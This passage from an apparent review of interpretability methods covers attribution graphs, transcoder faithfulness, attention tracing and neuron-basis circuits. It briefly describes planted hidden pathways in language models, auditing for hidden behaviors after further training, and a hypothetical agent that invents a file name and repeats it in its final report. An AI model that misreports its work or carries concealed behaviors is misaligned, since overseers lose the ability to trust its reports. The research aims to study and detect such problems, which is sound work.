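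Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the replacement model's steps match the original model's. The interventions in the case studies tested it for a few groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues also tested every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, switching off one feature at a time in the original model and recording how much each later feature changed.

The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean both ranked the connections identically. A feature's influence also predicted how much switching it off would change the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. The graphs are therefore fairly good at separating important features from unimportant ones.

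The 0.72 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares only how the effects rank by size, ignoring the sizes themselves and whether the effects are positive or negative. The experiment also held the MLP outputs fixed from the feature's own layer to two layers later. Direct effects within that range agree with the graph almost by construction, as explained in the section on testing graphs, so part of the correlation may reflect the method.

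In a broader test, the researchers made the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and measured how each model's internal vectors changed at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their squared difference is $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length. The figures are therefore consistent with responses that differed in direction but not much in size.

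The errors then build up over later layers. The directions agree less and less, and the sizes diverge so much that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. Larger transcoders did worse, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. The original model rescales its vectors as they change, which limits how far a disturbance can grow, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old size. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems. Their error was lower after one layer, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster after that.

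The case studies could succeed despite these results because they tested the graphs less strictly. The experiments changed whole groups of features, usually over whichever layer range had the largest effect, and mainly checked whether later features became weaker or stronger. A graph can correctly predict that suppressing "Texas" will weaken "say Austin" even if it is badly wrong about how much.

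Whether a model hallucinates can depend on the exact size of a feature's inputs, and the graphs are least reliable about those sizes. According to the account of the Karpathy error, weak recognition of a name was enough to push some "can't answer" features below their thresholds. That account relies more on the interventions that made Claude refuse than on the numbers in the graph.

### How a CLT can skip a step

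A replacement model may take different steps from the original model because of how its transcoder is designed. In the Copenhagen example, the graph built from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange or the chain of repeated Copenhagen features. If the original model does reinforce the two concepts this way, the CLT graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

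Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk to get simpler graphs. A CLT also reduces the chance that one missing feature will break a long chain and stop researchers from tracing it back. But it is hard to distinguish a chain that only repeats a concept from one that uses it to compute something new.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows a CLT misrepresenting how a small network with known steps computes its answer. The network has four inputs, each true or false. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Instead, its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The real network fails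 without the second step.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output directions, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 1, so the penalty is 0.76. If the feature writes equally strongly to four layers, the combined length doubles, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the penalty rises to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Activating a second one-layer feature with the same penalty would instead double the total to 1.52. Writing to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using another feature for an intermediate step in the CLT.

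The evidence from real language models is preliminary. A CLT for GPT-2 had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two types of transcoder led to different explanations of why the model continues a well-known software license with the word "sell". The per-layer graph showed a mix of memorized text and general features for lists of verbs, while the CLT graph showed almost only memorization. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", which suggests that these features matter. But nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be wrong about other steps.

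One reasonable objection in online discussion of this work was that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. This is a lower standard than the study's, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. That difference is important in itself to someone who wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. Another reader had already tried penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, as a possible remedy. In CLTs for Qwen 3 models, this hardly changed how the active features were distributed over the layers.

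### Per-layer transcoders can also memorize

Per-layer transcoders avoid shortcuts across layers, but they can still compute a single layer's output in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The network handles each position in a list separately, and a transcoder trained on varied lists learns the same solution. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature, absent from the original network, that recognizes this one list and outputs its answer. The sparsity penalty favors memorizing the list because that takes one active feature instead of three, so the problem grows with more repetition and a larger penalty.

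Olah also gives a reason to think the differences are limited. A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, not just at the end. There are many ways to sort a list, but if two sorting programs have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably using the same method. This argument is weaker for CLTs, which also have to match every layer's output but can produce a later layer's output from features computed much earlier.

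One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original layer does. A table called the Jacobian lists how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In the absolute value network, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorized feature makes the first three outputs depend on one another's inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorized feature disappeared.

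Transcoders for real models match poorly by this measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely resemble individual neurons. Without these features, the similarity was about 0.05.

It is unclear how high the figure should be. Olah argues that a perfect match would be undesirable, because neurons shared by several concepts have side effects that a good explanation should leave out. The figure also isn't directly comparable to the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found, because they tested a different model and tracked the effects of particular changes through it, while a Jacobian covers every direction in which one layer's input could change. Still, 0.3 is low enough to doubt that most features correspond to separate steps in the original layer.

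Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two open CLTs and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not resemble a single neuron either, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the network with known steps.

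The methods disagree about how real language models add numbers. The replication report by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs show lookup table features, such as "6 plus 9", instead of the helix. Training a transcoder preserves information but not necessarily its geometric arrangement, so it may break a continuous structure into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since in both the model calculates rough size and last digits separately. If they are right, the graph describes the steps correctly but doesn't show what they have in common.

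### Do interventions push the model into unnatural states?

Researchers check the graphs by intervening on the model, but an intervention may push the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Its response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply feature activations by as much as 15.

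Even much milder interventions can create unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on real models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and all three produced vectors outside the natural distribution.

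An intervention that produces unnatural activations is harmless if the later layers ignore how they differ from natural ones. It can mislead, however, if it gives the expected result through a "hidden pathway", which is inactive on natural inputs. As an example, Grant and colleagues construct a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One unit adds the first two input numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is inactive for every natural example of either class. The researchers then add the average difference between the classes to (0, 0, 1, 0), an example of B, and get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's output is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The experiment seems to confirm that the network uses the average difference to recognize A, even though this unit plays no part in classifying natural examples.

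In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on all of the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. Distrusting interventions that moved activations far from their natural values did not screen out the misleading successes. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified them with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance.

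Liu and Chen had more success by looking at what happened after the intervention. They forced later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test detected misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

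In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That method excludes the directions most likely to carry the real information, then searches for another direction that produces the desired answer, so it is especially prone to finding hidden pathways.

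These results are mildly reassuring for attribution graphs, although Liu and Chen did not test transcoder features. Researchers who test a graph take their directions from the transcoder rather than searching for one that produces the desired answer. But they often choose the strength and the layers by looking at the effect on the output, which is a limited search of the same kind. They can also use greater strengths than Liu and Chen did, and Liu and Chen's test often misses unnatural combinations of normal activations.

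An intervention is also stronger evidence when its result is specific. In the swap of "Texas" for "California" features, a hidden pathway would have had to produce "Sacramento" by accident. It is easier to imagine one that makes a model refuse or stop refusing, because there are only two outcomes and many disturbances could switch the model from one to the other. The refusal interventions are therefore more open to this objection than the state swaps.

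In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding the problem by training models to be interpretable from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in hidden tokens, so it is in a familiar situation when researchers hide part of a prompt to see whether it affected the answer. On benchmarks, it scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But hiding a token is a much simpler intervention than changing an internal activation, and a large enough change to an internal concept could presumably still put the model in an unfamiliar state.

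## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph can omit the step that most needs explaining, even if every step it shows is correct. For example, it may show which word the model copied but not why the model chose that word, or it may trace a refusal back to an error node and no further. It also omits inactive features (see the section on refusals) and covers only one output token of one prompt.

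### Copying without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier mention to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It doesn't show how the model picked "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad", because the method discards this information when it freezes attention. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this omission could count as a step backward, because researchers had already worked out how induction heads solve such prompts in tiny models.

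The omission matters more when the model needs knowledge to choose an answer. When Claude is asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. A model that had guessed B could have a very similar graph. The researchers searched manually and found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They could only guess at how the features affected the model's choice, because the effect ran through attention.

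### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Anthropic published a remedy in July 2025. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) explains where a head attends by splitting its attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

A head scores two positions at a time. The query position is the one where the head will write, and the key position is one it might read from. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a learned matrix and takes the dot product of the results:

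$$s = (W_Q\,x_q)^{\top}(W_K\,x_k) = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. A sparse autoencoder can describe each residual stream vector as a sum of active features, each with an activation $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $\epsilon$:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b + \epsilon$$

Substituting this sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of components. For feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side, the term is

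$$s_{ij} = f_i^{\,q}\,f_j^{\,k}\;d_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,d_j$$

The terms, including those for biases and errors, add up exactly to the score. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs made the head attend.

In a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops at the second "Mary". Claude completes it with "Sue". Kamath's team found two separate matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

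| Query side | "Token after Mary" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The total score is 5.0. Nearly all of it comes from the two matches, and the cross terms between them are close to zero, as they were in the real case. The real list was much messier and included several other kinds of interaction, such as a general tendency of these heads to attend to names.

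How much the head attends to "Sue" depends on the scores of the other earlier tokens as well as on its own score of 5. The head converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each token's weight proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score. If there is only one other token, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention when that token scores 3, but 12% when it scores 7. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it did *not* attend to another. The method can split the competing token's score too, but researchers still have to find the important competitor by hand.

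### Which head carried the edge?

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if we know what the head contributed to the graph. An ordinary edge between features at different tokens adds up the effects of every head and chain of heads that could have carried information between them. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has ten heads and a path can also skip any layer, there are $11^5$, or about 161,000, ways to cross five layers, not counting the different tokens a path could visit.

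Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Information can then pass through at most one head per edge. The part of an edge that attention carries from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is a sum over the heads of that layer:

$$\sum_h f_s\,f_t\left(d_t^{\top}\,O_h V_h\,d_s\right)\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

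The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what head $h$ reads and writes, and $\alpha_h$ is how strongly it attends from the target's position to the source's. Each term is called a head loading. Researchers pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and list the feature pairs that made those heads attend.

This design loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, which is that edges through MLP layers are exactly linear. Without that linearity, an edge may describe only a very small neighborhood of the prompt. The team also tried two designs that replace or decompose the output of attention layers, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

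### What the extended graphs found

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from first names to the titles before them. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the copying heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

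In the multiple-choice question, a query-side feature active when the model is about to answer such a question matched the "correct answer" features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed as expected, showing that these features guide attention. The researchers then tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They found features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question itself, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The extended graph therefore explains how the model selected the option it had marked as correct, but explains little about why it marked that option, which is what we would most like to know when an answer is wrong.

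The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, because the researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled a banana's color and compared it with the color in the question. Features on "banana" led to a feature for plausible properties when the question said "yellow", and to one for discordant statements when it said "red". The features on "banana" did not explain this difference, which came from the attention heads. One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

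The same heads also helped check whether 18+5=23. They appeared to use a feature for numbers five apart, without first computing the sum. If a model checks answers differently from how it produces them, it could in principle reject an answer it would have given. The experiments didn't test this.

### Attention heads outside a single prompt

Kamath and colleagues label a head by what it does on one prompt, which may be a small part of what it does overall. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's behavior over ordinary text. They used it to examine a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model had to pick a sentiment label or continue a dialogue between two speakers. Their best guess is that the head copies whatever the model has marked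 as relevant to what comes next, but they aren't fully convinced that it has only one function.

Another attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly does several things. It links the parts of long words, links newlines to earlier newlines, and links the two tokens that make up a year. The feature pairs correctly explained the individual years examined, and they suggested that the head would link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried all of those years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

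It is also unsafe to interpret an attention head from the *words* it attends to. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends to things that don't belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. But in an ordinary text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

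Researchers still have no replacement for attention that works as well as transcoders do for MLP layers. A good one would have to separate the unrelated functions of a single head. It might also have to combine functions that are each spread over several heads, though Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of such a function in a real language model. Attention is also harder to simplify because a head can compare many directions at once, while a neuron measures only one.

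Several partial solutions are available for open models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced graphs of Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia that include trained attention units, developed by OpenMOSS, as nodes and show the feature pairs that made each unit attend. Luger and colleagues point out that units of this kind each write in a single direction, so even copying may be split among many of them. Neuronpedia has also made HeadVis public, and it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

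Other methods change what they decompose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features in the joint space of queries and keys, without training an autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a head's weights into components and each attention score into contributions from pairs of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. However, these graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

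### When error nodes swallow the prompt

Standard graphs leave out attention by design. They also leave out the parts of the computation that the transcoder failed to learn, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter".

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request in scrambled text with erratic capitalization, and it refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its response, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

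A transcoder learns from ordinary text, so it tends to do worst on unusual text. Its dictionary is also too small to hold a feature for every concept the model has learned. Obscure people and events are presumably among the first to lack one, which makes hallucination harder to study because models most often make things up about those subjects. More generally, Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint replication report that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

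When Ameisen and colleagues simplify a graph into a diagram for publication, they also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognize a prompt as a math problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the output the resulting diagram explains. The completeness scores in the previous section apply to the graphs before this final simplification.

### Features that are too specific

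Even a well-learned transcoder feature may not match the concept a researcher is looking for. A transcoder can divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. For example, the twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" had no active feature in common. A smaller transcoder would split the concept less, but it would also capture less of the computation.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a transcoder has a feature for U.S. cities and another for New York. The New York feature can also supply the information that New York is a U.S. city, and the sparsity penalty favors using one feature instead of two. The general feature then becomes a feature for U.S. cities except New York. It would be inactive in a graph about New York, even though the model still represents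 New York as a U.S. city. If a "known entity" feature failed to activate on a familiar name for the same reason, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model did not recognize the name.

It can be hard to tell whether a graph is fragmented because of the model or the transcoder. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model really combines these rough clues or whether the transcoder has split a single mechanism. Grouping features into supernodes puts some of the pieces back together, but researchers have to do it again for each graph. Some have instead trained autoencoders with several levels of generality, so that broad and narrow features can coexist.

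### Why there is no single map of the model

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn the general method, researchers have to compare many graphs or find connections that hold for every prompt.

Transcoders seem to offer such connections. The virtual weight between two features depends on the prompt only because attention and normalization do. If we count only the direct path through the residual stream and ignore normalization, what remains is a fixed number:

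$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)^{\top} r_t$$

One could calculate this number for every pair of features and read the result as a wiring diagram of the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of one feature, which promotes the names of games, many of the strongest made no sense.

The pentagon from the first section shows why. Suppose a model has to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them unchanged. Each feature should then connect only to itself, with a weight of 1. But directions in a pentagon are 72° or 144° apart, so if each has a length of 1, every feature also has a weight of 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the remaining two. The model can tolerate these extra weights because the features rarely occur together. Someone reading the weights, however, would find 5 real connections and 20 spurious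 ones, half of them nearly as large as the real ones.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and suggests that they may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a whole model. Avoiding them was a major reason for studying one prompt at a time, because a source that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing to the graph, however large its weights.

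Interference also occurs in trained language models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output barely worsened the model's predictions, but still left about 100 million weights for a model that is very small by current standards. The researchers suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not help much and that the field needs to find better units.

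Testing every weight is out of the question in a large model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and therefore hundreds of trillions of possible connections. A cheaper method is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together:

$$V_{s \to t} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. This made the connections of the game feature much easier to interpret. But if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection scores zero. The method would therefore tend to miss the kind of connection by which "known answer" features suppress a refusal.

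The analysis works better when restricted to one narrow task. Most connections between features active on two-digit addition made sense. For example, the features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both promote numbers ending in 5. But few tasks are as easy to delimit as addition, and even for addition, the fixed weights leave out the information that attention moves between tokens.

### Long reasoning and agents

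These limits add up when a model writes a long response. A graph treats all the text before its output token as given, including what the model wrote. If a model makes a mistake early in its reasoning and then correctly derives the answer from it, the graph for the answer will show a sound derivation from a false premise.

Researchers therefore have to choose what to trace. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of the reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines their graphs into one for each sentence. Both approaches make the task manageable, but a set of graphs doesn't show how one step affected another unless researchers also trace the connections between them.

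An agent's run can be far longer and include files, search results and error messages. If an agent invents a file name early on and repeats it in its final report, a graph for the report would probably show the model copying the name from earlier in the run, much as it copied "Sally". To find out why the agent invented the name, a researcher would have to find the token where it first appeared and trace that one. The copying depends on attention over long distances, and Luger and colleagues note that researchers have studied the attention heads responsible for it less than other heads.

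## Are the model's own neurons a better unit than learned features?

Error nodes, split features and skipped steps all come from the transcoder, not the model, so a graph drawn with the model's own neurons would avoid them. Researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed impossible to interpret, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up too quickly.

### Why learned features replaced neurons

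In 2023, Anthropic researchers had a person rate how interpretable the units of a small one-layer model were, on a scale that went up to 14. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 12. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

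The most important comparison for attribution graphs is by Ameisen and colleagues (March 2025). They compared their transcoders with the model's original MLP neurons, switching off every neuron below a certain activation. Both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders beat these thresholded neurons on interpretability and on the measures of graph quality.

The baseline needs a threshold because nearly every neuron in a modern model has some activation on every token, and that is far too many neurons for a person to examine. A transcoder learns to reproduce most of an MLP layer's output with only a few active units, while ordinary training doesn't directly optimize for having few active neurons.

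However, a simple threshold may not be the fairest test of neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a linear correction, the most active neurons preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did. Activation may also be the wrong criterion for selecting neurons, because a neuron can be strongly active without affecting the answer.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the output. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers", and "likes" to "like" after "The athlete that the manager". The difference between the two logits, $y$, measures how strongly the model prefers the right form. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 such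 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

Arora's team made two changes to earlier methods. The first was to use the neurons' own activations as units, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons with learned features had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which is a mixture of all the neurons in the layer.

They suspect that this works because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors the individual entries of the output vector. So some of the older evidence that neurons make poor circuits was not about neurons in the usual sense.

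The second change is that they calculate each neuron's contribution with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the effect on $y$. This took ten backward passes in their setup, compared with one for RelP, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

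RelP makes the model linear around a single prompt, much as attribution graphs do, by freezing attention patterns and normalization. It also has to deal with the neurons themselves, since no transcoder has replaced them. Llama's neurons are gated, which means that each one takes two measurements of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = g\,s(g)$$

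Here $s(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 when $g$ is very negative, meaning the gate is closed. RelP treats $s(g)$ as a constant, which leaves a product of two linear quantities. A product has no natural division between its factors, so RelP splits it evenly. For example, if the gate side is 2 and $u$ is 3, the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit 6 to each, or 12 in total, so RelP halves the gradients and credits 3 to each.

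A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, $x$ and $x'$, times the gradient of $y$ in this linear model:

$$\text{score} = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "managers" and 1 for "manager", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $y$, its score is 0.4. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

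The researchers use the linear model only to rank neurons, and they test the resulting circuit in the original model. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and check how much of the preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{none}}}{y_{\text{full}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

If $y$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with all neurons at their averages, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second test instead sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others unchanged, which should make the preference disappear.

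About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has almost half a million neurons at each token. Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features when found with integrated gradients, but about the same size when found with RelP. The autoencoder circuits also had the advantage that they could include an error term as a unit. The method also worked without matched pairs of sentences, which matters because few interesting behaviors come with ready-made pairs.

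These results show that neurons can compete with sparse autoencoders on a simple grammar task. They don't overturn the comparison from March 2025, which involved transcoders, a different model and graphs for varied prompts. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team never ran its own gradient-based tracing on neurons. Arora's team also didn't test its tracing method against cross-layer transcoders. It is unclear whether neurons or cross-layer transcoders give smaller graphs until someone compares them on the same prompts, selecting units the same way.

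Attention also keeps working normally in these tests. The 100 neurons are a small part of the MLP computation, but the circuit relies on many attention heads that it does not explain.

### Dallas again

Arora's team then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, except for 12 they excluded by hand.

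This left 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the supernodes that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the neurons' activations also had the expected effects. For instance, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. The model's top answer changed for every group except "state".

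Two models and two kinds of unit led to the same diagram, which is striking, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and discarded 234 of the 257 neurons. They also chose one strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times the original activation. The diagram shows that neurons for these steps exist, but it shows little about what the other 234 were doing.

Their experiment with a single neuron is more convincing. The neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group and responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The researchers varied its strength on 50 similar questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This would be expected if the model identifies the state first and this neuron then helps it get from the state to the capital.

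Some of the other descriptions would have been hard to interpret without the rest of the circuit. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The descriptions came from an earlier project, where their purpose was to predict when a neuron is active, so they can miss how the neuron affects the answer.

### What disappears along with the transcoder

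A graph of neurons has no error nodes for the MLP layers, because it uses the layers' own neurons instead of an approximation of them. In the graph for Claude's refusal of a scrambled request, error nodes hid how the model had recognized the request as harmful. A graph of neurons would show neurons to inspect at every token, though they might not be interpretable.

Learned features can miss a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and concerns autoencoders from 2024. However, a circuit of features needs replacements at many layers, which could make the loss greater.

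Unlike transcoders, neurons also need no separate training. They keep their positions when developers train the model further, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that such comparisons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in models after further training.

Like a feature graph, a neuron graph leaves attention unexplained, because RelP freezes it. Its edges may also be less reliable when activations change. Doubling all of an active transcoder feature's inputs doubles its pre-activation, but doubling both measurements in a gated neuron quadruples their product, even with $s(g)$ frozen. The contributions still add up correctly for the original prompt, but only because the rule assigns half of the product to each measurement.

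### Does a neuron have one main job?

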